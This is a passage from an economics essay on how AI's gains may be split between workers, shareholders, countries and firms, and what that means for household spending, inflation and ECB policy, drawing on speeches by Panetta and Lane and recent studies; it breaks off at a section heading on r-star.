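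Other data only partly support the finding. Government records analysed by Tucker, a Census Bureau researcher, show a consistent pattern by age and industry, and a study of California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory, whom Lane cites, saw no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though they found hints of slower hiring of young people. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, traced this discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also acknowledged that after they improved their data, estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the exact method. The main result in the first version of the paper, a 13%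 decline, was an estimate of this kind.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would be too small to explain the fall in the American labour share. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations. The missing jobs therefore come to roughly 1% of employment and less than 1% of pay, because young workers earn less than average. If none of these people had found other work and output had stayed the same, the labour share would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. But many did find work in other occupations, so total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

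### Signs of new tasks

New tasks are harder to find in the data than lost ones. ADP assigns every worker to an occupation from an official list drawn up in 2010, so someone who supervises AI agents has to go under an older heading, such as software developer or office manager. If that job replaces an old one under the same heading, the payroll data show no change. Panetta said in May that 60% of people do tasks that did not exist 80 years ago. That figure comes from comparisons over decades, which nobody can yet make for jobs that appeared in 2025.

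The indirect signs are mildly encouraging. In the ADP data, employment of people over 40 grew somewhat faster in occupations where AI mostly helps people with their work. Employment also grew for experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice, which is hard to write down and therefore hard for a model to learn. The European firms that added jobs while using AI for research may be creating work in the sense Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, since new products need people to develop and sell them.

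Employers also appear to value AI skills. Minniti and his co-authors cite Drydakis (2024), who found that university graduates who knew how to work with AI got more interview invitations and had better salary prospects. But a wage premium can arise without any new tasks. When few people can use a tool, those who can will earn more, even if the tool only helps them do an old job with fewer colleagues. The premium would shrink as more people learned to use it.

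AI also creates work in construction. Roytburg reported that in the Fed's early September survey of business conditions, a manager in the Chicago area said data centres were keeping construction and manufacturing out of recession. Electricians and builders are gaining from AI, but much of their work will end when the data centres are finished, whereas a new task in Panetta's sense would continue for as long as firms used the technology.

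### Which path the evidence favours

In the United States, owners of capital are clearly gaining relative to workers, but the link to automation by AI is weak. The best evidence for that link concerns young people in exposed occupations, and it is worth taking seriously but not strong enough to explain the national figures. In Europe, the study most relevant to the ECB points mildly the other way, since firms that adopted AI kept their staff and paid them more. That is compatible with Panetta's first path, but it does not show that workers received a full share of the gain or that AI gave them new tasks.

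So the data point to automation for one group of American workers, but to neither path for the economy as a whole. This could change quickly, because most of the firm-level evidence predates the AI agents of 2026, and firms still reorganising their work may not yet have changed how many people they employ.

On both of Panetta's paths, workers' expectations may affect spending before any of these statistics change. In the ECB's consumer survey, as Lane reported, about 43% of workers thought new technologies would improve their productivity or job opportunities, 34% expected no effect and 23% feared losing their jobs or having worse prospects. The young and the university-educated were more optimistic than others, although the American payrolls and the European patent data suggest these groups are most at risk. Senior executives in the United States, Britain and Australia expect AI to reduce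 employment, while employees there expect an increase. If the executives are right, some households that now feel confident will have to revise their plans.

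## Do those who gain spend more, and do they spend early?

Workers' expectations about AI affect inflation only if they change what workers spend. Panetta's argument holds only if households differ in how much of an extra euro they spend, and if they respond to income they expect as well as income they have. European households do differ, but not by much. There is less evidence that people spend income before they receive it, and most of that evidence concerns shareholders.

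### How much of an extra euro households spend

In a survey of household finances, mostly carried out in 2017, the ECB asked people what percentage of a lottery prize equal to a month's income they would spend over the next 12 months, rather than save or use to repay loans. *The role of MPC Heterogeneity for fiscal and monetary policy in the Euro area* (Albacete, Fessler and Pekanov, 2024) analyses the answers of more than 63,000 households, nearly all in the euro area. The average answer was 46%, and country averages ranged from 33% in the Netherlands to 57% in Lithuania. Many people said they would spend none, half or all of the prize.

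Poorer households would spend more of the prize. Those with the least cash-on-hand, meaning income plus financial assets, would spend about 59%, and those with the most about 42%. This 17-percentage-point gap is only a third of the one between workers and owners in the earlier example. If 1% of national income moved from the households with the least cash-on-hand to those with the most, consumption would fall by 0.17% of national income. Albacete and colleagues calculated that a government handout to the lowest-income tenth of households would raise consumption by only 11% more than the same handout to the highest-income tenth.

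The true gap between workers and owners could be wider, because many households with a lot of cash live mainly on their pay, and surveys reach few of the very rich people who own a large part of the stock market. People may also misjudge what they would do with a prize.

A lottery prize also differs from a pay rise because it comes only once. A person who wins €3,000 may save most of it, but can spend all of a €3,000 pay rise every year. In the simplest theory, rich and poor alike eventually spend nearly all of a permanent gain, so it matters little who receives the gain.

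The figures can also change within a few years. Banco de España's *Spanish households' marginal propensity to consume between 2017 and 2022* (2025) used the same lottery question and found that the propensity had fallen, considerably among higher-income households. The fall accounted for about half the rise in Spain's saving rate over those years. A central bank that relied on the 2017 answers would therefore expect too much spending from the better-off.

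The households most inclined to spend are also badly placed to spend early. Belloc and Molina (2026) studied people in 23 European countries who live hand to mouth, with little money they can access quickly. Most own a home or other property, which they may be able to borrow against. Those without property have the highest propensity to consume and no collateral for a loan.

### Why the rich save more

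Households with high lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. In a 1998 paper, *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Christopher Carroll, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that a wish to spend the money later, or to let their heirs spend it, cannot explain how much they keep. The simplest explanation he found was that they value wealth for itself, or for the status and power that come with unspent money.

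In his model, people tire of extra consumption faster than they tire of extra wealth. With invented numbers, a person might divide what she has so that

*wealth kept = consumption² − 1.*

If she has 1, she consumes all of it. If she has 5, she consumes 2 and keeps 3. If she has 11, she consumes 3 and keeps 8, so she spends only 1 of the additional 6.

Lane cited the paper in his July speech for a different explanation, habit. The difference matters to a central bank. If owners of capital save their gains from AI out of habit, their spending will eventually catch up, and the weak demand on Panetta's automation path will pass. If they want the wealth for its own sake, demand will stay weak as long as the income goes to them, and the natural rate of interest will stay lower too.

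### When the distribution changes total demand

Economists can split the effect of any change in incomes into two parts:

*average change in spending = average propensity × average change in income + covariance.*

The covariance measures whether the people who gain more also spend a larger share of their gains. If two people with the propensities from the European survey, 0.59 and 0.42, each receive €100, they spend €101 in total. If the first person receives the whole €200, spending is €118, and if the second does, it is €84. When everyone has the same propensity or gains the same amount, the covariance is zero and a central bank can ignore the distribution of gains.

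Auclert (2019), in *Monetary Policy and the Redistribution Channel*, applied this reasoning to interest rates. A rate cut changes how earnings are distributed, benefits borrowers at the expense of savers, and reduces the real value of debts if unexpected inflation follows. In Italian and American data, those who gained from a cut tended to spend a larger share of any extra income than those who lost, so all three effects probably make monetary policy stronger. In a 2015 draft, Auclert stated the condition more generally, for any economy-wide shock that affects households unequally, and AI should be such a shock.

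The condition also shows that Panetta's distinction between workers and owners may be too coarse. The workers most exposed to AI are often well paid and may already save a lot. Finance ranks near the top in exposure to AI. In the Austrian part of the survey that Albacete and colleagues used, people in financial services had an average propensity of 0.40, compared with 0.59 for people in the arts. If AI moved income from bank employees with a propensity of 0.40 to rich households with a propensity of 0.42, the labour share would fall but consumption would hardly change. A central bank therefore needs to know who loses income, as well as who gains it, to judge the effect on demand.

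In *Incomplete Markets and Aggregate Demand* (2015), Iván Werning, an economist at MIT, showed that under certain conditions an economy of unequal households responds to interest rates exactly as if it had one average household. Poor households with no savings react little to a rate cut itself, but they spend much of the income they earn when others start buying more. Under those conditions, their weaker response to the rate cut and their stronger response to the extra income cancel out.

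The main conditions are that everyone's income rises or falls by the same percentage as national income, and that the risk of losing one's income doesn't get worse in bad times. The value of people's assets and the amount they can borrow must rise and fall in proportion to national income too. Werning also assumed that households that own assets have a particular willingness to shift spending from one year to another.

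AI has not necessarily broken these conditions, even though share prices have grown much faster than pay. Werning's result concerns how incomes and assets react when the economy speeds up or slows down, for instance after a rate change, and a lasting shift of income to owners could leave that reaction unchanged. Lane's warning that firms might replace workers with AI in a recession is more relevant to the conditions. Jobs would then become less secure just as incomes fell, and changes in interest rates would have more effect than they would with one average household. Share prices that swing more than the economy does would also strengthen the effect of rate changes. AI may therefore make interest rates more powerful, even if the redistribution itself has little effect on total spending.

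### Why euro area households save so much

Between 1999 and 2019, euro area households saved about 13% of their disposable income. The rate surged during the pandemic, fell almost back to that level by spring 2022, then climbed to 15.4% by mid-2024 and stayed high. Dimou, Flaccadoro and Gareis (2025), in *The household saving rate revisited*, traced the causes for the ECB.

From 2022 to 2024, income from dividends, interest, rents and self-employment grew unusually fast. More of this money goes to higher-income households, who save more of it. This is part of what Panetta expects on the automation path. Government support against high energy prices also raised incomes. Inflation had reduced the real value of people's wealth, so they had some reason to rebuild it, and higher interest rates increased the return on saving. AI was not among the causes, and the rise began before ChatGPT came out.

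Since mid-2024, rising wages have pushed saving up more than any other factor. Wages have been catching up with earlier inflation, but households have not raised their spending by the full amount. Lower interest rates and a recovery in wealth have roughly offset this effect on saving. The slow response counts against Panetta's new-tasks path, because these workers were slow to spend even money they had already received. It fits Lane's view that people change their spending gradually. However, these workers had just suffered a severe loss of purchasing power, and they might react differently to a raise that took them above their old standard of living.

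The ECB economists' model could not explain all of the increase, and they suspect uncertainty accounts for some of the rest. In November 2025, about half of the respondents to the ECB's Consumer Expectations Survey said they were saving partly as a precaution. A similar share were saving because they expected changes in taxes or benefits.

Dimou, Dossche and colleagues (2026), in *Consumption and saving amid uncertainty*, then compared people who found their financial future hard to predict with people who did not. They looked at both plans and behaviour:

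| | Uncertain households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to reduce usual spending | 53% | 42% |
| Plan to delay or cancel major purchases | 37% | 26% |
| Plan to look for extra income or change career plans | 35% | 22% |
| Reported monthly spending | Almost €200 lower | |

The last row is based on what people said they had spent, after allowing for differences such as country. About half of the gap was in everyday goods and services, and the rest was in durable goods such as cars and appliances. The uncertain households saved the whole difference. Yet when the ECB asked about their plans to save, they differed much less from everyone else. People seem to know they will spend less but do not necessarily think of it as saving, so questions about planned saving may miss precautionary saving.

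A gap of €200 is large, since Dimou and colleagues put €100 at slightly less than 5% of average monthly spending. If AI made another tenth of households uncertain and they cut their spending by €200, total consumption would fall by almost 1%. Moving 1% of national income from the poorest to the richest group in the lottery survey would reduce consumption by about 0.3%. This uncertainty could therefore matter more for inflation than the redistribution. The estimate for uncertainty is probably too high, because uncertain people may be thriftier for other reasons and the figures rely on memory rather than bank records.

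Perceived job security affects how predictable people find their finances. Among employed people who thought they were relatively likely to lose their jobs, 35% found their finances hard to predict, against 25% of the others. In April 2026 the average expected probability of job loss was 8.8%, up from 8.2%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Consumer inflation perceptions jump while growth outlook weakens* (2026). But the war in the Persian Gulf had begun a few weeks earlier and consumer confidence had fallen sharply, so AI may not have caused the increase.

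### Worry about AI and plans to save

The most direct evidence on AI comes from the United States, and it contradicts the simple view that those who gain spend more and spend early. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) summarised two briefs on workers' views of AI, based on a national panel of about 1,300 household heads. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10%. Among people with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%. Far more people, 60%, expected layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry.

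In *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving*, Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026) found that these worried workers expected to save less, whereas on Panetta's second path they should be saving more. Workers who feared for their jobs were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect their saving rate to fall over the next year, after the economists allowed for income, age, education and recent saving.

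One reason is the cost of living, which can leave workers with little to save. About 41% of workers in the 2025 survey said they could not afford what they had bought the year before. Those who also feared losing their job to AI were especially likely to expect to save less.

Nor does a lower saving rate always mean higher spending. Suppose a worker earns $4,000 a month and saves $400, or 10%. She expects her hours to be cut and her pay to fall to $3,400, of which she plans to save $170, or 5%. Her saving rate halves, but her spending falls from $3,600 to $3,230. Workers like her weaken demand, as Panetta expects, but because they expect less income, not because they are building up savings.

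In the survey, workers who expected AI to make them more productive were less likely than others to expect a lower saving rate. This hints that the hopeful workers on Panetta's first path are not spending ahead of a raise. Among workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive, an estimated 14% were more likely to ask for a raise, compared with 2% to 6% of other workers. But only 6% of workers strongly agreed, too few to have much effect on wages across the economy.

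All these answers are about plans, and the European results show that plans to save can be poor predictors of actual saving. The groups were also small, since a tenth of the employed people in a panel of this size is barely more than a hundred people.

*Threats of AI?*, a study from Luxembourg by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, comes closer to measuring what people do. The researchers surveyed workers about the risk that AI and other advanced technologies posed to their jobs, and compared the answers with the workers' contributions to voluntary pension plans. Workers who saw more risk contributed more. To test whether the perceived risk caused the saving, the researchers used factors that should affect saving only by changing how people see the risk. The effect appeared mainly among people in less stable jobs.

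This supports Panetta's mechanism, but Luxembourg is small and very rich, and someone who pays more into a pension may be putting less into a savings account. The studies make it plausible that people who fear AI spend less, either as a precaution or because they expect to earn less. They do not show that this fear has already noticeably reduced total consumption.

That could change quickly if affluent households lose confidence. Baumann, Caprari and colleagues (2025) found in *Consumer confidence and household consumption decisions* that high-income households in the ECB's survey react more strongly to economic news. They also have more spending they can easily postpone.

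### What shareholders have already spent

Shareholders are the clearest case of people spending gains from AI before AI has produced them. American share prices rose by about 80% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, by Bigot and Espic (2026) for the Banque de France, estimates that rising wealth accounted for around half of the 2.1% growth in American consumption in 2025. When people's wealth rises, they feel able to spend more, can borrow more easily and need less precautionary saving.

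That estimate covers all wealth, but several forecasters have tried to isolate shares linked to technology or AI. Fortune (2026) reported a calculation by the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of large technology companies. Fortune (2025) reported one by Bernard Yaros of the consultancy Oxford Economics, and Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025) reported one by two JPMorgan economists. The percentages for Yaros and JPMorgan assume total American consumption of about $21 trillion.

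| Forecaster | Share gains counted | Added to US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon | $3.8 trillion on the Magnificent Seven in 2025 | 0.4 percentage points in the fourth quarter |
| Yaros | A year of gains on technology shares | Nearly $250 billion a year, or 1.2% |
| JPMorgan | Gains on 30 AI-linked shares | $180 billion, or 0.9% |

The results depend heavily on how much people spend per dollar of new wealth. Pantheon's figures imply about 2 cents. Oxford Economics' *US wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* puts it at 4 cents for shares. *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, by Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025) at the Fed, finds just over 1 cent for shares and about 5 cents for housing. On the same $3.8 trillion gain, 1 cent per dollar adds $38 billion to consumption and 4 cents adds $152 billion, or between 0.2% and 0.7% of total consumption.

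The Fed economists think their figure for shares is low mainly because of who owns shares. They compared quarterly consumption since 1989 with the wealth of two groups. For each extra dollar of wealth, the top fifth of households by income spent 0.8 cents and the rest spent 7.5 cents. As wealth became more concentrated, the national average fell from about 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards.

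This supports Panetta's assumption that owners spend little of what they gain. But a small fraction of several trillion dollars is still a lot of money. This is how wealth could come to matter more for American consumption since the 1990s, as Bigot and Espic found, even as people spent less of each dollar of wealth. In the worked example, automation became inflationary once owners spent a little under 2 cents per euro of new wealth. The American estimates fall on both sides of that figure, so they don't show whether owners' spending outweighs workers' caution.

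It is also hard to tell whether rising share prices cause people to spend more, because expectations of good times raise share prices and may also raise spending, even among people who own no shares. But data on who is spending are consistent with a wealth effect. *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy*, a post by economists at the New York Fed, found that households earning more than $125,000 a year had driven the growth in retail spending since 2023. A later post, Liberty Street Economics (2026), found that the divide in spending matched the growth of financial wealth more closely than the growth of earnings. However, The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, argued that fears of a consumption boom dependent on share prices were misplaced, and JPMorgan's economists thought AI shares probably explained only a minority of the increase in spending.

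In Europe the effect is much smaller. Shares made up nearly 40% of American households' gross wealth in 2025 but only 15% in France, where people keep more of their money in property and bank deposits. Much of that 15% is stakes in unlisted businesses, often the owner's own, whose value does not move daily with the stock market. European share indices have also gained less from AI because, as Panetta told the Italian bankers in July, chipmakers make up a smaller part of them.

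European households own American technology shares, mostly through funds. *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), estimates these holdings at about €440 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. If the shares rose by 30%, their owners would be €132 billion richer. If they spent 1 to 4 cents of each extra euro, they would spend between €1 billion and €5 billion more, less than 0.1% of euro area consumption.

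Panetta's automation path is therefore more plausible in the euro area than in the United States. If AI made European workers more cautious, spending by European shareholders would do little to offset this. A crash in AI shares would also reduce consumption less directly in Europe than in the United States, although Oxford Economics finds that people cut their spending more when share prices fall than they raise it when prices rise. The ECB warned in May 2026 that a sharp fall in American technology shares could make it harder for European companies to raise money, which would affect even workers who own no shares.

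## How the gains are spread between countries and between firms

European households own a small part of the American AI boom through their funds. Europe's other gains depend on where companies build AI and which firms use it. According to Nordqvist, Panetta said in Kyiv that differences in the speed of adoption could alter trade, capital flows and exchange rates, and that larger companies might adopt AI faster than smaller ones. All these factors can affect euro area prices, sometimes in opposite directions.

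### Lane's scenarios for Europe

In his July speech, Lane set out several ways AI activity could spread around the world. In one, AI stays mainly in the United States and China, and Asian companies still supply most of the components. European firms then build little and use little extra energy. But they buy chips, metals and fuel on world markets, where demand from American and Chinese data centres pushes up prices. Euro area inflation rises somewhat, much as it does after an energy shock.

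If AI spreads widely to Europe, investment and energy demand rise there too. This adds to the early pressure on inflation, especially if firms need local data centres and equipment to use the technology. Europe would also gain more capacity, which should ease the pressure later.

In Lane's third case, Europe could license AI from abroad and invest little of its own. Suppose the translation agency pays an American company €5,000 a year for a model that saves it €20,000. The agency is €15,000 better off, but the data centre and the electricians who wired it are in Virginia. Incomes in Europe could be high while investors moved their money to the United States and China. Lane expected this to push down r-star in Europe.

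He did not say what this would do to inflation. If r-star falls and the ECB leaves its rate unchanged, policy becomes tighter and inflation tends to fall. European capacity would also grow without a building boom first. Households could offset the downward pressure on inflation by spending their higher incomes, but in the euro area they have recently been slow to spend even the pay rises they have received.

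| Scenario | Investment in Europe | Early effect on euro area inflation |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays in the United States and China | Little extra | Somewhat higher, through import prices |
| AI spreads to Europe | Strong | Higher, through demand at home |
| Europe licenses foreign AI | Weak, possibly falling | Probably lower, unless households spend the gains |

Lane saw signs of the third scenario in Europeans' large holdings of American technology shares and their payments for American intellectual property. Those payments rose fivefold in a decade, according to his March speech. But they cover much more than AI, and multinationals' tax arrangements can affect where companies record them.

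The euro area also trails the United States in digital investment. Its digital investment in 2025 was just over 60% higher than in 2014, while a similar American measure had more than doubled. Digital investment made up about 13% of all investment in the euro area and 27% in the United States. Europe is still investing more than it did, so it has not reached the point where AI abroad reduces investment at home.

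### Capital flows and the euro

When European pension funds buy shares in American AI companies, they need dollars. If enough funds sell euros to get them, the euro weakens. Suppose it falls from $1.20 to $1.08. An American server priced at $12,000 then costs a European firm €11,111 instead of €10,000. If imports priced in dollars make up a tenth of what households consume, and sellers pass on half the increase, consumer prices rise by about 0.6%. European exports also become cheaper for Americans, which adds to demand.

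AI may lower some of those dollar prices. If American companies become productive enough to sell the server for $10,800, it costs the European buyer €10,000 again. The dollar price of oil doesn't fall in this way, so a $90 barrel goes from €75 to €83. A weaker euro therefore raises inflation most through goods that AI does little to make cheaper.

In his March speech, Lane said that higher productivity abroad should lead to less investment and more saving in the euro area, with the surplus savings going abroad. He also expected cheaper American exports to raise real wages in Europe, unless American firms drove European ones out of technology-intensive industries.

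Poorer countries may lose capital as well. The National Bank of Ukraine (2026) expects AI to raise neutral interest rates more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If actual rates follow the same pattern, savers in emerging economies will have a reason to move their money to advanced economies, which would weaken emerging economies' currencies.

However, the exchange rate has not reliably followed this pattern. Panetta said in his February speech that the dollar lost up to 8% against the euro between April and May 2025, after the United States announced tariffs, even though the AI boom was well under way. He listed a further rise in the euro among the things that could keep inflation below target. Investors had also begun to hedge more. When a European fund buys American shares but sells dollars forward to protect itself against a weaker dollar, the forward sale largely offsets the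 purchase's effect on the exchange rate. Europeans can therefore invest heavily in American AI without weakening the euro much.

### Early and late adopters in the OECD's trade model

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimated how much each country would gain over ten years, including the gains it gets through trade. Four of the five authors work at the OECD. They began with the productivity of each industry in each country:

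*productivity gain = gain on each task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in AI adoption.*

They set the gain on each task at 30%, a cautious average from experiments. In an example where the other figures are invented, if AI can help with half the tasks in finance and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity in finance rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%. In a country where adoption rises by only 10 points, the gain is 1.5%.

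They then put these gains into a model of 76 economies and 45 industries that buy from one another, based on trade in 2019. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, so customers at home and abroad benefit and switch to it from less productive competitors. Each country's results therefore combine cheaper domestic goods, cheaper imports, and sales gained from or lost to foreign rivals.

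| Speed of adoption | AI's addition to annual growth in real income per person, OECD countries |
|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Medium (the central case) | 0.1 to 0.95 points |
| Fast | 0.2 to 1.2 points |

The slow case also assumes less capable AI than the other two. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are among the countries that gain most, because finance and IT make up a large part of their economies and their firms adopt AI readily. Mexico and Colombia are among those that gain least. Adoption matters more than the mix of industries. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, instead of about 0.1.

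Filippucci and colleagues found that a country gains little from AI if it fails to adopt it while others do. They switched off adoption in one country at a time while all the others went ahead. Imports became cheaper, but foreign competitors undercut the country's own producers, which cancelled nearly all of the benefit. The typical OECD country gained only 0.03 percentage points a year. On an income of €30,000, that comes to about €90 a year after a decade, compared with almost €3,000 at the top of the central range.

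Late adopters may learn from their suppliers. A shop that buys from a logistics company using AI might start using AI to manage its own stock. If such learning is strong, productivity gains in several central and eastern European countries are 30% to 40% larger, and in some Latin American countries they triple. These results are the most speculative because they assume a much stronger effect than earlier research on innovation found. The poorest countries, which the results do not cover, may have the most trouble catching up. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, in *AI and the global productivity divide*, point to these countries' lack of knowledge-intensive services, where most of the gains from AI occur.

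The model has no central bank or saving decisions, so it cannot predict inflation. It does suggest that if Europe adopted AI late, cheaper imports would slow inflation directly, while weaker sales by European producers would hold down incomes and spending. Panetta described a similar effect in February, though AI was not the cause. The volume of euro area imports from China had risen by 27% since the beginning of 2024, and their prices had fallen by 8%. Inflation was already slowing for the goods most exposed to this competition, although the overall effect was still limited.

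Like the forecasts that Lane compared, these estimates are based on evidence from before the AI agents of 2026. If agents make the gains larger everywhere, countries and firms that fall behind will also miss out on more.

### Italy

Panetta applied the same reasoning to Italy in his address of 29 May, published as Banca d'Italia's *The Governor's Concluding Remarks* (2026). He said AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to Italian labour productivity growth if firms adopt it slowly, and more than 1 point if it spreads quickly and widely. The figures come from a Bank of Italy study of how productivity changes pass between firms that supply one another.

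Over ten years, slow adoption adds about 2% and fast adoption more than 10%. Since the turn of the century, output per hour in the private sector, excluding finance, has risen by 6% in Italy and by between 13% and 34% in the other large euro area economies. Fast adoption would therefore bring a larger gain in a decade than Italy has had so far this century.

Italy's working-age population is also shrinking. In 2025 Panetta estimated that without productivity gains, and with the same share of people in work, GDP would fall by 11% between 2024 and 2040, or about 0.7% a year. Slow adoption of AI would offset less than a third of the loss, while fast adoption would more than offset it.

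Lane put the possible gain for the whole euro area at more than 4 percentage points over the next decade, according to Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026). That is roughly 0.4 points a year, closer to Italy's slow case than to its fast one.

AI use is less common among Italian firms than in the EU as a whole. Eurostat found that 16% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used it in 2025, compared with 20% in the EU and 26% in Germany, and Banca d'Italia says Italy appears to be falling further behind. In a separate survey at the beginning of 2026, 30% of Italian firms used AI, but only about 5% used it intensively. Most firms with generative AI used it to write text. The surveys differ in timing and method, so the gap between 16% and 30% is a poor measure of progress.

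This matters to the ECB because it sets one interest rate for 21 countries. Suppose pay rises by 3% a year in Italy and in another euro area country, and AI is the only source of productivity growth in both. If Italy gets the slow gain of 0.2 points and the other country gets 1 point, unit labour costs rise by 2.8% a year in Italy and 2% in the other. After ten years, Italian costs have risen about 8% relative to the other country's. Italy has no currency of its own to devalue, so its exporters would have to accept lower margins, hold down pay or lose customers. An interest rate that suited the average of the two countries would suit neither. Lane warned in March that uneven adoption could make productivity, wages and investment diverge across euro area countries.

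Panetta said, more hopefully, that in earlier technological revolutions the countries that applied a technology well often gained more than those that invented it. The OECD results support him on adoption, but they leave out the profits from producing AI, so they cannot show that users gain more than producers.

### Large firms and small firms

In the ECB survey that Lane cited in March, almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees said their staff used AI, compared with 60% of small ones, though many of them use it only lightly. In November, economists told Warsh that AI use was "wide but shallow" and that firms, rather than the technology, set the pace of adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026).

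Large firms can spread the cost of new software, legal advice and training over more sales. A small firm may also lack a manager who knows what to buy. Panetta thinks firms adopt AI too slowly, partly because each considers only its own return and not the benefits to its customers and suppliers.

Small firms may still catch up. In his 2 July speech, *Finance for innovation and artificial intelligence as drivers of development*, Panetta (2026) expected AI agents and more powerful portable computers to lower costs and remove barriers, though he still wanted governments to prevent a few firms, sectors or regions from taking most of the benefits. In the ECB survey, small and large firms both planned to devote an average of 9% of their investment to AI in 2026. Smaller firms that already used AI heavily planned to devote more than large ones did.

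### Mark-ups

The speed at which other firms catch up affects prices through the mark-up:

*price = cost × (1 + mark-up).*

Suppose AI again cuts the cost of a translation from €90 to €70, but only at the largest agency in the city. The others still charge €100, a mark-up of 11%. The largest agency doesn't need to pass on the whole saving, because its rivals lose money if they charge less than €90. It can take their customers by charging €89, a mark-up of 27%. If the rivals adopt AI too and competition brings the mark-up back to 11%, the price falls to about €78.

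When a few firms lead, customers get part of the saving at first and the rest only after other firms catch up, which delays disinflation. If rivals go out of business before they catch up, the leader may raise its price again. But the effect on inflation ends when the mark-up stops rising.

The evidence that AI does this is thin. Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* reported Lane's finding that euro area firms that use AI intensively had faster revenue growth and higher operating margins and earnings per share. The advantage was smaller when banks and other financial companies were excluded. Well-capitalised firms were more likely to adopt AI, so some of the intensive users may already have been more profitable before they adopted it.

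Even if AI caused the higher margins, customers may have gained too. At a price of €89, the large agency's margin on each job rises from €10 to €19, while its customers pay €11 less. To find out how much of a saving firms pass on to customers, economists need data on prices and costs as well as profits. Filippucci and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming competitive markets with fixed mark-ups. If leading firms raise their mark-ups, prices will fall by less than the model predicts.

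The companies that sell AI could also keep part of the saving. Five American firms hold about three quarters of the world's computing capacity, according to Banca d'Italia. If they charged the agency €10 more per job for access to their models, its cost would fall only to €80, and half the gain would go to their shareholders. Filippucci and colleagues assumed that competition between AI companies would prevent this over the next ten years, and described the market as dynamic. If they are wrong, much of the income could leave Europe even if it adopts AI quickly.

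## What central banks can measure, and whether distribution is their business

If AI's gains are spread unevenly, governments can tax profits, pay for training or enforce competition law. A central bank can do none of these things, and several people who have held senior central banking posts think it should leave distribution to politicians.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in his 2018 book *Unelected Power* that officials whom voters cannot remove should not make big choices about who gets what. Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, said in a 2021 speech that long-run inequality has causes that interest rates do not affect, and that central banks help most by keeping inflation low and the economy stable. Warsh complained in a lecture in April 2025, before he became chair, that the Fed had strayed into subjects such as climate change and inclusion,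 on which it had no business making political judgements.

Carstens's point has a basis in an old theoretical result from the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who showed that a policymaker generally needs at least as many instruments as targets. The ECB relies mainly on one instrument, the deposit rate. If inflation is 3% while translators are losing their jobs to AI, the ECB would have to raise the rate to lower inflation and cut it to protect the translators.

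A further objection is that a central bank does not need to know who gains. Whether workers spend ahead of a raise or save out of fear, the effect ends up in the inflation figures, and the central bank reacts to those in the same way whatever caused the change.

A change in interest rates takes a year or two to have its full effect, so the ECB has to judge whether a rise in spending will last. Suppose household spending is 1% higher than it forecast. Workers in new AI jobs might be spending more because they expect raises for years to come. Or shareholders might be spending more after a jump in share prices that reverses next spring. This month's figures would be the same in either case. A rate rise would suit the first case, but in the second, most of its effect would come after spending had fallen.

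This answers the objection only if the possible causes of a change in spending last for different lengths of time and the central bank can tell them apart. If it cannot tell them apart, knowing that distribution matters does not help it set rates.

### What Panetta asked for

The constitutional objection applies to a central bank that tries to change who gains from AI, which Panetta did not propose. He asked central banks to understand how the gains are distributed while keeping to their mandate. The reports by Reuters and Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor mention neither a new target for the ECB nor a proposal to set interest rates in favour of workers or owners.

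Panetta had made the same distinction in Rome in July. He compared the present with the Belle Époque, the decades before the First World War, when rapid innovation came with great inequality and growing rivalry between states. Central banks are "not the main actors" in dealing with such tensions, he said, but they have to understand how the tensions affect the economy and the way interest rates work. He recalled that epidemiology became part of the policy debate during the pandemic. Central banks followed infection forecasts then, without anyone thinking they wanted to take over health policy, because lockdowns stopped people from spending.

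Warsh's conduct supports the reply. He had criticised the Fed for straying from its remit, yet he asked at Jackson Hole who would get the surplus from AI. He evidently saw no contradiction, and there is none if the answer is used only to forecast inflation and employment.

The idea was not new at the ECB either. Piero Cipollone, a member of its Executive Board, said in July 2024 that AI was likely to create winners and losers, according to Bloomberg (2024). He thought this could change people's propensity to consume and their access to credit, and so how demand responds to a change in interest rates. Panetta makes the broader claim that the distribution of the gains also affects how much demand there is before the central bank acts.

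The objection still has some political force, though. A central bank that publishes research on who is losing from AI will soon be asked to help those people. Panetta's position makes the limits of the bank's job harder to see, because a governor of the Bank of Italy also advises the country on economic policy in general. In July, Radiocor's *AI* reported his call to invest in skills and support the workers most exposed to the technology. He was addressing policymakers in general, but a listener could easily think he was describing part of the bank's job.

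### How distribution enters r-star

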